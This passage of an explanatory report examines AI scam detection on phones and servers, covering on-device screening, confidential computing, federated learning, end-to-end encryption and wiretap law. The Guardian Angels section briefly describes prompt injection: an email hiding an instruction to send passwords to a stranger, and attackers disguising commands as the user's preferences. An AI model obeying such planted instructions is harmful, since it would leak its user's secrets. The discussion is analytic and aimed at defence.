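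Most call screening also covers only ordinary phone calls, while many scammers use internet calling apps. Samsung appears to be working on scam detection for these apps. *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that a test version of the company's One UI 9.5 software contains code for it. Samsung hasn't announced the feature and may never release it.

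The code lists 14 apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Instagram, Google Meet and KakaoTalk. It points to South Korea as the first market and handles China separately. The user would choose which apps to protect, and the analysis would run on the phone. Some of these apps encrypt calls so that only the participants can hear them, but software on a participant's phone can still access the audio.

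The code includes text saying that the phone will check all incoming and outgoing calls in the chosen apps, and a notification asking the user to tap "Start". If Samsung checks every call automatically, its software will listen to many family conversations. Requiring a tap will greatly reduce that listening, but a victim who already trusts the caller has little reason to start the check.

### Voices

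The Samsung code also includes two checks on the caller's voice. One compares the voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker, with South Korean National Forensic Service recordings of known scammers. The other looks for signs that software has altered or generated the voice. The Korean carrier KT has offered both for ordinary calls on Galaxy phones since July 2025.

Voiceprints could help identify an experienced criminal who has a new number and a new script, but only if that person's voice is already in the collection. They are useless against text messages. Detecting artificial voices could expose the scam in which a caller clones a daughter's voice and says she has lost her phone, which the handshake between phones would miss. But some honest callers also use artificial voices, including people who have lost their own through illness.

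A voice check raises privacy problems even though it needs no record of the words. A voiceprint identifies the caller, who hasn't chosen to use the assistant, and many legal systems give such data special protection. A false match is also more serious than an ordinary false positive because it links a particular person to a crime.

### Joining calls to payments

A phone company may notice a suspicious call, and a bank may see that the customer is about to send money, but each may lack the other's information. Two South Korean partnerships try to combine it.

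SK Telecom has connected its scam detection to the monitoring system at Industrial Bank of Korea. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom spreads its AI net* lists four detectors, which cover bait text messages, phishing in chats, calling patterns typical of phone scams, and attempts to authenticate a transaction with someone else's identity. The bank can use the resulting risk level to block a transfer or withdrawal. In a trial of about two weeks, the system prevented 26 phone scams and saved about 590 million won ($400,000).

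These results are encouraging, but they come from the companies involved and cover a short period. TelecomTV gives no figures for scams the system missed or honest payments it stopped. The results also don't show how many of the 26 scams the bank would have caught with its own data.

LG Uplus and KB Kookmin Bank signed a similar agreement in November 2025, described in the Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus and KB Kookmin Bank Use AI Call App "ixi-O"*. LG Uplus will send the bank suspicious findings from its real-time analysis of calls, its checks for malicious apps, and its records of visits to risky web addresses. The bank will then monitor the customers concerned and may freeze their accounts if it suspects a phone scam. The companies will also consider working with the police in cases of actual harm.

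The bank may need very little of this material. In the payment example earlier, knowing only that there had been a long call from an unfamiliar number made a scam much more likely. A phone company could therefore send the bank a short-lived risk flag without sharing the conversation. Even a flag gives the bank new information about a customer's private life, and a mistaken one may leave the customer unable to pay the rent. A permanent joint record would be riskier, because lenders, advertisers and investigators could find uses for it.

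### An assistant that reads everything

*Guardian Angels*, a 2025 essay by Gwern Branwen (revised June 2026), makes the most ambitious proposal. Gwern's great-aunt had stopped trusting herself to handle phone calls. She let her voicemail fill up and had her daughter screen everyone who wanted to reach her. Gwern predicts that AI-driven scams will soon put most people in the great-aunt's position, and proposes software to do what the daughter did.

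A Guardian Angel would be a language model trained to emulate one person, the principal. Training would start with the principal's emails, chat logs and other writing. The model would then keep learning from new material by continually updating its weights, whereas an ordinary chatbot relies largely on notes or earlier text included in its prompt. When several versions of the model disagreed about what the principal would want, the system would ask the principal and train on the answer. It would screen every incoming message and could also write, plan and direct other AI agents on the principal's behalf.

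Gwern speculates that a model of one particular person would be harder to trick than a general-purpose assistant. A general-purpose assistant has to serve anyone, so an instruction hidden in an email to send some passwords to a stranger may look like a legitimate request. A model of one person would treat the instruction as text in a suspicious email, because that person would never want to do that.

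Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, outlines a guardian that focuses more on what the user is about to do. It would draw on recent keystrokes, document changes, relationships and calendar pressure, and look for signs of tiredness or hurry. This might help when a scammer's messages are flawless but the victim is rushing to empty a savings account. Forethought expects that people would tolerate having such a system on only if it were very reliable.

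Neither proposal comes with evidence that it stops scams. Gwern's planned prototype would train on about a gigabyte of the author's own text, and its main test is whether it can write publishable essays. The expected price of more than $1,000 a month at first would exclude most of the people scammers target.

Readers of the proposal raised several objections. One doubted that the model would resist manipulation, because attackers would change their methods. They could disguise their instructions as information about the principal's preferences, which the model is built to learn. Another pointed out that people's wishes conflict. With someone addicted to sports betting, the model might have to choose between finding better odds and helping them stop. Similarly, a scam victim wants both to send the money and to avoid being cheated.

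A faithful copy may also repeat the victim's mistakes. A model trained on a lonely person's trusting replies could respond just as trustingly to a scammer posing as a new partner. Gwern answers that the model should produce what the principal would, but at higher quality. One critic replied that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the right goals. To protect the principal from a con, the model has to depart from the principal's judgement at the right times, and imitation alone can't teach it when to do so.

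Security is another concern. Gwern accepts that a Guardian Angel would contain the most sensitive data possible and wants to run it on tamper-proof servers. One commenter suggested using several limited agents instead, each with only the information its task requires, so that a break-in would expose less. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels* asked whether the same method could reproduce a successful scammer. It probably could, since a scammer's past conversations can also be used as training data.

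### Climbing only for the scams that remain

Reading everything is hard to justify while cheaper and less intrusive checks can stop part of the fraud. An operator can decide how far to go as follows:

1. List the scams that its users suffer, with the number of cases and the losses for each.
2. Apply the checks that read no content, and cross off the scams that they stop.
3. For each remaining scam, identify the earliest evidence that would distinguish it from honest behaviour.
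4. Move up to the lowest rung that contains this evidence, and read only where that scam is likely to occur.
5. Measure how many extra scams the new access catches, and remove it if the gain is too small.

Applying this procedure to the British figures would mean starting with verified calls and restrictions on phone settings against bank impersonation, and name checks against altered invoices. Purchase scams are the most common type, but the best evidence of them is probably in the seller's website or bank account, so reading customers' private chats might add little. The case for reading conversations is strongest for investment and romance scams, which together cost £260.7 million in 2025, about 45% of losses from authorised scams. Even for these, the assistant could read only conversations with recent contacts, and begin only when someone mentions money or an investment.

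In the last step, the operator should weigh the loss of privacy against the additional scams caught by reading conversations, a number that a vendor's headline figure can hide. If an assistant with access to every conversation catches 60 scams in 100, but checks that don't read content would have stopped 25 of those 60, then reading the conversations catches 35 more.

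## Deciding where the reading takes place

Once an operator has decided what its assistant will read, it has to choose which computer will read it. A phone and a server can run the same kind of classifier on the same message, but the choice affects who could get hold of the message.

In an invented job scam, a stranger who claims to be a recruiter chats with Marta about remote work for four days, then writes on the fifth: "You've got the job! Send the £60 training deposit today and we'll refund it with your first pay." An assistant could analyse that message in three places. It could run on her messaging provider's ordinary servers, just as webmail services analyse email on theirs. It could use on-device processing on her phone, which sends no content to a server. Or it could run on a server that uses confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory that even the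 server's owner should be unable to inspect.

The table shows who besides Marta and the scammer could read the message at each stage. The last two columns assume the chat is end-to-end encrypted, so only the people communicating can read the message, not the service carrying it.

| Stage | Ordinary server | Marta's phone | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The provider | Nobody | Nobody |
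| Analysis | Staff with access, and anyone who breaks in | Anyone who has hacked her phone | Anyone who defeats the hardware, or the operator if it changes the software |
| Result | The provider | Nobody | Nobody, if the design works |
| Afterwards | Anyone who obtains the provider's stored copy | Anyone who can unlock her phone | Anyone who can unlock her phone, if the server has deleted its copy |

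### The provider's ordinary servers

A webmail provider can read the mail it delivers, so its filter can use everything in a message. The provider can run as large a model as it can afford and update the filter for every customer at once. It can also compare mailboxes. If the fake recruiter sent the deposit message to 5,000 people, the provider could detect the repetition, but Marta's phone could not.

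Google (2024) reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This is Google's own figure, and because most junk mail is sent in bulk, it is probably a poor measure of how well Gmail stops scams written for one person.

The disadvantage is that the provider has a readable copy of everything. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) notes that hackers may steal such a copy, an employee may look through it, and a business partner or government may ask for it. A privacy policy can forbid some of this, but anyone who obtains the copy can still read it.

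### The user's phone

Google launched Scam Detection for phone calls in November 2024. The feature runs entirely on the phone, and on Pixel 9 and later it uses Gemini Nano, a small language model. During a call, the model looks for patterns common in scams. The phone stores no audio or transcript and sends none to Google. This protects privacy, but a user who wants to complain about a false alarm has no record of what set it off.

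Google's Scam Detection for calls is off by default and never runs on calls with saved contacts, according to Google. Scam Detection for texts in the Google Messages app is on by default, but also only for people outside the user's contacts. A third version, which checks notifications from other chat apps on Pixel phones, is also on by default, but it works only in English and gives no warnings while the user is inside the chat app, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*.

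Whether people get this protection depends on which phone they have, though those with old or cheap phones may need it just as much. In the United States, Google offers call screening on the Pixel 6 and later, but phones older than the Pixel 9 use simpler AI models. In the other countries where Pixels have the feature, users need a Pixel 9 or later. Scam Detection for texts has reached more than 20 countries, but the version that runs Gemini on the phone began with the latest flagship phones in the United States, Canada and Britain.

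Google Messages also does less of its work on the phone than Scam Detection's description suggests. When Google introduced the feature, it said that all message processing stays on the device. But Scam Detection is part of a broader setting called "Spam protection". Under that setting, the app uploads any web link in a message for checking, according to Google's help page on spam detection, which predates the changes of October 2026. Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages itself and use the resulting signals to improve its models, which extends spam filtering to phones that can't do their own. It temporarily stores the phone numbers of senders who aren't in the user's contacts.

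Whether the text of the deposit request stays on Marta's phone therefore depends on how the scammer sends it. It would stay there if she and the scammer both use Google Messages with RCS, the successor to SMS, because those chats are end-to-end encrypted. The text might leave her phone if it arrived as an ordinary SMS.

### What a small model gives up

A phone has far less memory and computing power than a data centre. The main language model that Apple runs on its devices had about three billion parameters in 2024, as Knodel and colleagues report, while the largest cloud models may have trillions. Google's announcements don't compare the accuracy of Gemini Nano, its on-device model, with that of its cloud models, so outsiders can't quantify how much accuracy is lost by running the smaller model on the phone.

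Research on other models suggests the loss depends heavily on training. The Korean model trained on phone scams outperformed GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, missed every rental scam. Both are larger than Apple's phone model. A small model can probably learn to recognize a familiar script, such as the fake call from the bank, quite well, but it is more likely to fail when it has to work out what is wrong with an unfamiliar deal.

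Slow scams are harder to detect because a model may have to connect, for example, a recruiter's request for a deposit with promises the recruiter made days earlier. Larger models tend to be better at this.

### A protected server in the cloud

In October 2026, Google extended its screening of texts to the cloud. Pogorelec reports that cloud-based Gemini models do the stronger analysis of messages from unknown senders, and that users have to opt in through a setting called Enhanced protection. Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, reports that the setting was reaching users by 23 October. Gangwar (2026), in *Here's how you'll enable Enhanced Protection in Google Messages*, found that a pre-release settings screen offered enhanced, standard or no protection and marked the last "not recommended".

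The analysis runs on Private AI Compute, a confidential computing system that Google introduced in November 2025. If Marta had opted in, her conversation would take roughly this route, based on the technical brief, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025):

1. Hide the user. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, which conceals the phone's internet address. A separate server has already confirmed that the phone is genuine and given it an anonymous token, so Marta's identity doesn't travel with her messages.
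2. Encrypt. The phone encrypts the conversation so that only an approved Google server can decrypt it.
3. Analyse. The approved server passes the conversation over encrypted connections to Google's AI chips, where a Gemini model processes it as readable text.
4. Return. Another protected server checks the model's response against Google's policies, and the phone receives the result.
5. Delete. The servers discard the conversation at the end of the session.

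The encryption in step 2 is useful only if the server is running the right software. An engineer might have added a line that copies every message to a file. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. The server's processor calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the loaded software that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor signs the digest with a key built into the hardware, so a tampered server can't send the digest of the approved version instead. A checker compares the signed digest with a list of approved ones and refuses to connect the server if the digest isn't on the list.

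Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the servers are checked. The phone comes with a public key, and Google's internal key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts data only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Marta's phone therefore never examines the fingerprint of the server's software and instead relies on Google to check Google's own servers.

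### What users still have to trust

In *Private AI Compute*, Google's announcement of the system, Yagnik (2025) promised that nobody else could access users' data, "not even Google". The auditors found strong protection against a rogue employee, even an administrator with control of many servers, but warned that Google could still expose the data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". For example, the company could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies messages to another system.

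Anderson and colleagues considered this risk unavoidable. The model has to process readable text on some chip, and whoever designs the chip could add a way to extract the text. They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. Still, the difference matters for a system that reads private conversations, because a government that wants access will demand it from the company.

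Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the audit. It excluded the phone apps that use the system and the AMD technology that protects the memory of the general-purpose servers. The app decides which conversations leave the phone, so a mistake in the app could expose messages even if every server worked perfectly. The audit also took place a year before Google began screening texts this way.

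The auditors found a possible side channel, a leak through a system's observable behaviour rather than its data. Under certain conditions, an attacker might use the timing of traffic through the relay to work out which user had sent a request, but not what the message said. The auditors rated the weakness as hard to exploit, and Google replied that requests from many users create enough noise to make such matching difficult. That defence would be weaker for a service with few users.

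Researchers keep finding flaws in protected hardware that companies have already deployed, whereas the most widely used encryption methods have withstood decades of scrutiny. Knodel and colleagues describe a series of practical attacks on protected hardware, some by people with physical access to the machine and others by programs running alongside the protected one. Instead of attacking the encryption, the attackers often infer secrets from traces of the computation, such as which parts of a shared memory cache it has used.

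Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024 for the company's AI features in general, has a similar design. It processes readable data inside protected hardware and deletes it once the user has the response. To let outsiders check the software, Apple publishes every version it uses in a log designed to reveal tampering. Apple also X-rays hardware during assembly to look for anything unexpected.

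Google publishes the digests of its server software. Experts can use a digest to confirm that a program is the same one they have already inspected, but not to learn what an uninspected program does. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Pixel owners can check their phone's network log to see when the phone has used Private AI Compute.

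### Filtering email without decrypting it

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. However, it is far too slow for language models. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate of about $5,000 for each word that an average-sized model processes. Another method divides the calculation among several companies, which would have to collude to read anything, but Anderson and colleagues judged this infeasible for modern AI as well.

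A word-counting filter needs much less computation. In *Pretzel* (2017), Gupta, Fingler and colleagues showed that an email provider could run one on mail it can't read. Their method relies on turning multiplication into addition. The filter described earlier multiplied likelihood ratios of 40, 10 and 0.5 to get 200. It could instead add their logarithms, 1.6 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 2.3, which is the logarithm of 200. Adding encrypted numbers is fairly cheap. In outline, the system works like this:

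1. The provider encrypts the score of every word in its filter and sends the list to the user's computer.
2. The user's computer decrypts the email and adds up the encrypted scores of the words in it. It can't read the scores, and the provider can't see which words it has chosen.
3. The user's computer adds a random number to the encrypted total and sends it to the provider. The provider decrypts it but can't tell how much of the number is random.
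4. The two computers carry out a short joint calculation that removes the random number, compares the total with the threshold and tells the user only whether the email is spam.

This method took the provider roughly five times as much computing as ordinary filtering, and the user's computer had to store the encrypted list and do some of the work. That might be practical for email. But the method only suits simple classifiers, which are poor at catching a polite recruiter. The provider also can't notice that thousands of people have received the same message.

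Some information still leaks because the user learns a verdict on each email. A spammer with an account could test many versions of a message and gradually work out which words the filter penalises. The provider also needs some people to let it read their mail so that it can calculate the word scores.

### Learning from messages that stay on phones

Federated learning trains a model on private messages without collecting them. *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system that detects scam chats and, if the user agrees, has an AI take over and keep the scammer talking. Each phone trains its own copy of the model on its own conversations and sends a server only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The server averages the changes from many phones, giving more influence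 to those with more data, and sends the improved model back to all of them.

Suppose one phone has trained on 30 conversations and gives the phrase "training deposit" a weight of 2 as a sign of a scam. Another has trained on 10 conversations and gives it a weight of 4. The average is (30 × 2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 40 = 2.5. Every phone then uses this average, although no conversation has left the phone where it took place.

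The updates can still reveal private information. If only Marta's phone changes the weight for the name of a particular clinic, whoever runs the server can infer that her messages mention it. With larger models, attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates. Hossain and colleagues defend against this by adding random noise to each update, a technique called differential privacy, and by combining updates so that whoever runs the server shouldn't see any one person's contribution. More noise hides individuals better but generally makes the model less accurate.

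Their main results don't show how large that loss would be for scam detection. Over as many as 30 rounds of training, the system kept an engagement score of about 0.80 and a score for leaking personal information below 0.0085, but both scores concern the AI's replies to scammers. Safety and novelty also held up when the researchers added noise, but those results don't measure how many scams the model would miss either.

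Federated learning would also require a change to Scam Detection for calls, because a phone can't train on conversations it has already discarded. The system designed by Hossain and colleagues keeps logs of flagged chats on the device. If Marta mistakenly marked the recruiter "Not a scam," her answer would also make other people's phones less likely to flag the same scam.

### Is the conversation still end-to-end encrypted?

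A messaging service that promises end-to-end encryption has to consider whether an assistant breaks that promise. Knodel and colleagues use a strict definition in which nobody but the sender and the recipients may learn anything about a message's content, including whether it contains a particular word. A scam score is information about the content, so an assistant that automatically sent its scores to the operator would break the promise even if the text never left the phone.

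The paper derives four recommendations from this definition. Providers should not train shared models on encrypted messages. They should process messages on the user's device whenever possible. When it isn't possible, they should process them only in a way that prevents third parties from seeing or using the content without breaking the encryption. They should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default. AI features should generally stay off until the user opts in.

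The newer designs do unevenly on these tests:

| Design | Keeps readable content from third parties | Avoids training a shared model on private chats | Off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for texts | Yes, apart from uploaded links | Yes, unless the user reports a chat | No |
| Enhanced protection | No, it relies on protected hardware | Yes, if the servers delete chats as promised | Yes |
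| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No, it relies on protected hardware | Yes | Yes, in 2024 |
| Pretzel | Yes | Depends on the source of its training mail | Research prototype |
| Federated scam detection | Yes, apart from leaks in the updates | No | Research prototype |

On-device screening comes closest to passing. The uploaded links are an exception, since a link in an encrypted message is part of its content. Knodel and colleagues accept that popular encrypted apps make small exceptions of this kind, such as fetching a preview of a link, provided that users can turn them off. Google's users can turn off spam protection, but the default setting still conflicts with the recommendation that people opt in. (None of this applies to ordinary phone calls and SMS, which have no end-to-end encryption to break.)

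Federated learning doesn't meet the definition, which allows no leakage at all. The shared model is trained on private messages, so the output anyone gets from it depends partly on other people's conversations. Adding noise reduces what a user can learn about those conversations but doesn't eliminate it.

Confidential computing fails the strict definition of end-to-end encryption because its security depends on the hardware and the company that runs it, not on encryption alone. Knodel and colleagues reached this conclusion about Apple's system, and it applies equally to Private AI Compute if Google uses it to screen encrypted chats. They still consider protected hardware substantially better than ordinary servers. An operator can therefore offer such screening, but it should tell users plainly that the conversation no longer has the full protection of end-to-end encryption, and it should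 not use the messages for anything else. The strict definition would rule out even the anonymous statistics that Google's brief allows services on Private AI Compute to collect.

One objection is that Marta may show her own messages to anyone she likes. Pixel owners can already circle a suspicious text on the screen and ask Google's AI to assess it. Knodel and colleagues reply that this is one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in feature sends messages out routinely, and the company that promised to keep them confidential encourages its use.

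The reply is persuasive for writing aids and chat summaries, which people can request when they want them, but weaker for scams. Marta thinks she has found a job, so she has no reason to circle anything, and she may never have opened the settings menu. On-device screening that is on by default could warn her without giving Google her conversation. The only recommendation it would break is the one on opting in, though critics of scanning on phones fear that governments could use it for other purposes.

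### Sending only the doubtful conversations

If an operator needs a cloud model, the phone's model can first select which conversations with strangers to send to it. BEC-Guard similarly examined the content of an email only when its sender looked suspicious.

Suppose users have 1,000 conversations with strangers, of which 10 are scams. If the phone's model forwards 100 conversations, including 9 of the scams, the cloud model receives 91 honest conversations instead of 990. It can then dismiss most of those 91 without alerting anyone. But it never receives the tenth scam, so it can't correct the phone's mistake. The phone's threshold therefore has to be low enough to forward conversations that look only slightly odd, and the operator should test the phone's model mainly for scams it fails to forward.

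## The other person's consent and the law on interception

Usually only one party to a conversation has installed the assistant. Suppose that Marta, the target of the fake recruiter, gets a call from Daniel, a real one. He isn't in her contacts, so her phone analyses the call. While arranging an interview, he mentions that he can't do Thursdays because he has chemotherapy. The phone finds nothing suspicious and discards the audio. Marta agreed to this when she switched the feature on, but Daniel didn't. Google's Scam Detection plays a beep at the start of a call and during it, so he may notice that something is running without knowing what it is.

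### Whether a machine's reading invades privacy

Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, say that people who worry about AI and privacy usually worry about what somebody might do with their information. A thief might use their bank details, or a lender might use a diagnosis. Elliott and Soifer call these security interests. Privacy, in their view, concerns how other people perceive us. We choose what to reveal to an employer or a friend, see how they react, and learn something about ourselves from the reaction. A "perfect voyeur", who watches someone but never does anything harmful with the knowledge, therefore violates that person's privacy without affecting their security.

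That kind of violation requires an observer who can understand what they see or hear. If Marta's phone only turns Daniel's words into a score, nobody has formed an impression of him. Daniel still has an interest in the audio not leaking.

Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, argues that people lose privacy when another party gains knowledge of personal facts about them, and that this party can be a machine, even if no human looks. On his account, a machine forms beliefs by reliable processes and can act on them without consulting anyone. Suppose the phone had mistaken Daniel for a scammer and hung up. He would have lost a candidate because of a machine's belief about him, even though no human would have learned about his illness from the analysis.

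Elliott and Soifer could answer that the lost candidate is a security matter. The two sides would then agree that the phone had harmed Daniel but disagree about what to call the harm. Their real disagreement is about the call that goes well. Kerr can say that Daniel lost some privacy even then, but he claims only that machines can diminish privacy, which leaves open whether this wrongs anyone.

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish two kinds of access to personal information. Weak access means only acquiring the information, as a camera does when it records someone. Strong access requires another subject to perceive or understand the information. A machine's weak access can still lead to strong access later if a person reads what it collected. They leave open whether an AI agent could have strong access itself. They think this may happen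 relatively soon if understanding the information's meaning is enough, but is less likely to happen soon if consciousness is required.

Operators are adopting language models to detect scams because the models follow a conversation better than simpler filters do. A filter that counts the word "urgent" understands nothing, but it is more plausible that a model understands a conversation if it can explain what is wrong with a rental deal. Better detection therefore makes it less convincing to say that nobody is listening.

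Machine reading can also protect privacy. Register and colleagues suggest that a medical chatbot with secure data might offer "accessless" advice, meaning that no person sees the patient's information. A human doctor can't offer this. Gwern's great-aunt had her daughter screen her callers, and the daughter must have learned a lot about them. Software that kept no record of the calls would avoid that loss of privacy.

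An operator can act without deciding which of these views is right, because on all of them Daniel is worse off once a person receives his words or a system uses them against him. Analysing the call on the phone itself and deleting it immediately removes most of the objection, though Kerr's would remain.

### One-party and all-party consent in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that this does not apply if the interception is meant to further a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong). Marta's consent would normally be enough under that rule.

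California is one of about a dozen states that require every party's consent. Section 631 of its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) forbids reading a message in transit, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of all parties. Section 632 covers recording or eavesdropping on confidential conversations, and section 632.7 covers recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 for each violation, so a service that handles millions of calls is an attractive target for a class action.

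The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes two older California cases on who can be liable for eavesdropping. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who taped his own phone call and later played it to others had not broken the law, because a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone else to listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The listener could be liable even though one party had invited her. The court objected to an "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

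Marta has also invited the assistant to listen. *Rogers* protects it if it functions as her own tape recorder, but if it is a second listener working for its operator, *Ribas* suggests that her invitation doesn't bind Daniel.

### How courts have treated automated reading

The Gmail litigation, with its main ruling in 2013, tested whether automated reading counts as interception. Google scanned emails to choose advertisements, and the plaintiffs included people who had written to Gmail users from other services. Google relied on the Wiretap Act's exemption for what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business. Judge Lucy Koh limited that exemption to interceptions that help transmit a message or are incidental to transmitting it, and found that scanning for advertising did not qualify. She also refused to assume that people consent to scanning by sending an email to a Gmail address.

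The purpose of the scanning mattered more than the absence of a human reader, and most of the claims went forward. In 2014, however, Koh declined to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because what each person knew and had agreed to varied too much. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop scanning Gmail to personalise advertisements, but it continued scanning for spam and malware.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which transcribes customer-service calls and suggests replies to the staff answering them. The first complaint, about calls to Verizon, failed in 2024 because California exempts telephone companies and their agents, according to Top Class Actions' *Google AI listens to, records customer service calls, class action claims*. In February 2025, the court let an amended version proceed. Google had argued that its software was not a "person" under section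 631, but the court answered that Google, as a corporation, is a person and acts through its technology, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).

The harder issue was whether Google counted as a third party. Federal courts in California have used two tests. Under the extension test, a software vendor is a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the capability test it only has to be able to do so. The *Ambriz* court chose the capability test, partly because another clause of section 631 already deals with use. Google's terms allowed it to use call data if the client company gave permission.

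The case is still unresolved. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argued in August 2026 that Google can't rely on its client companies' policies for consent. In September, Google was seeking dismissal of their third amended complaint, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

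Other courts have followed the capability test. One let a suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for Domino's and learns from the calls. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe a similar ruling in November 2025 against Invoca, whose software analyses calls for companies. These rulings let the claims continue but did not find any company liable.

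Defendants have won on several other grounds:

- In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, found that the evidence showed at most that a vendor could read chat messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025).
- In *Popa v. Microsoft* (August 2025), the same court required a concrete injury before someone could sue over tracking on a website. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that this may undo *Ambriz* in federal court, since the ability to cause harm is not itself a harm.
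- In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), an Illinois federal court applied the ordinary-course exemption to RingCentral, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas report that the court considered the AI analysis essential to RingCentral's service and distinguished it from advertising. The plaintiff had sued only under federal law.
- In *Guerra v. Papa John's* (June 2026), a judge held that section 632.7 doesn't cover call centres whose staff use internet-connected computers, as Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) explains. An assistant on a mobile phone would find it harder to use this defence.

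Google won another ruling in July 2026, this time over the Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. The court also refused to consider an injunction because the plaintiffs could turn the features off. That reason wouldn't apply to Daniel, who can't change the settings on Marta's phone. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

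In one case involving protective software, users of a browser security extension sued its owner, Gen Digital, for intercepting their exchanges with search engines. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in October 2025 because the users had not shown that Gen Digital was an outsider to those exchanges. They had installed its product, and it could hardly check websites without receiving some of their browsing data, according to Joachim (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception*. The ruling helps an operator sued by its own user, but is much less help against a claim by someone like Daniel, who has installed nothing.

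A pending suit against Granola, an AI notetaker, is closer to his position. The software captures a meeting's audio from the user's computer, and Granola allegedly advertises that the other participants won't see it in the meeting. Notifying them is optional. By default, Granola allegedly uses anonymised meeting data from some subscriptions to improve its models, and people without an account can't opt out. The plaintiff says the breach of California law counts as the wrongful purpose that cancels one-party consent under federal law. If courts accept this, a national operator could not rely on the federal rule for calls that involve Californians.

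None of these suits involved a scam detector that runs on the user's phone. Google's Scam Detection for calls is in a fairly strong position, since Google can't readily use audio that the phone neither stores nor sends. Cloud screening is riskier under the capability test, and training a model on the calls is riskier still. The beep may not establish Daniel's consent either, since it gives him less information than a spoken notice that is already being challenged in court. In a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answers calls for Chipotle, the plaintiff heard that the call would be recorded but argues that she wasn't told an outside AI company would use it.

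### The questions American regulators asked

In August 2024, the FCC opened an inquiry into tools that analyse calls as they happen, warn people about likely fraud and block similar calls later. It asked how the tools work, how they affect the privacy of both the caller and the person who answers, and whether it should set privacy requirements for them. Google had demonstrated its call detection a few months earlier.

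The inquiry collected comments but imposed no rules. The FCC's later proposals, in the Ninth Further Notice of October 2025, focused on verifying callers' identities and showing them to the person called. That approach avoids the consent problem because it doesn't require anyone to listen to the call, but it has the same limits as other sender checks.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 5(1) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications, unless "the users concerned" consent or a law authorises it. The plural "users" suggests that both Marta and Daniel have to consent. Since the end of 2020, the rule has covered messaging apps as well as traditional phone services.

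Read strictly, this would have made spam filters unlawful, because a spammer never consents. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, dealt with the problem in Opinion 2/2006. It distinguished between kinds of email screening by what the provider was looking for:

- Viruses. A provider may scan for them because the directive requires it to keep its service secure.
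- Spam. The Working Party accepted filtering on similar grounds, since enough junk can cripple a mail service. It wanted providers to tell customers about the filter and let them switch it off.
- Other predetermined content. A provider needs the users' consent or specific legal authority to look for this.

A text that spreads a fake login page to thousands of people belongs with spam. A romance scam is harder to classify. It endangers the victim's savings but not the network, so the security argument barely applies, and software that follows the conversation looks more like a search for predetermined content. EU lawmakers passed a separate temporary law to let messaging services scan for child abuse material, which suggests that a good purpose isn't enough to make scanning lawful.

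The opinion is advisory and predates assistants on phones. On-device processing gives an operator a better argument, because Article 5(1) restricts people "other than users". If Marta's phone analyses her call without sending anything elsewhere, arguably no outsider has intercepted it. The argument gets weaker once the phone sends the conversation to a protected server or reports it to a bank.

### Advance approval in South Korea

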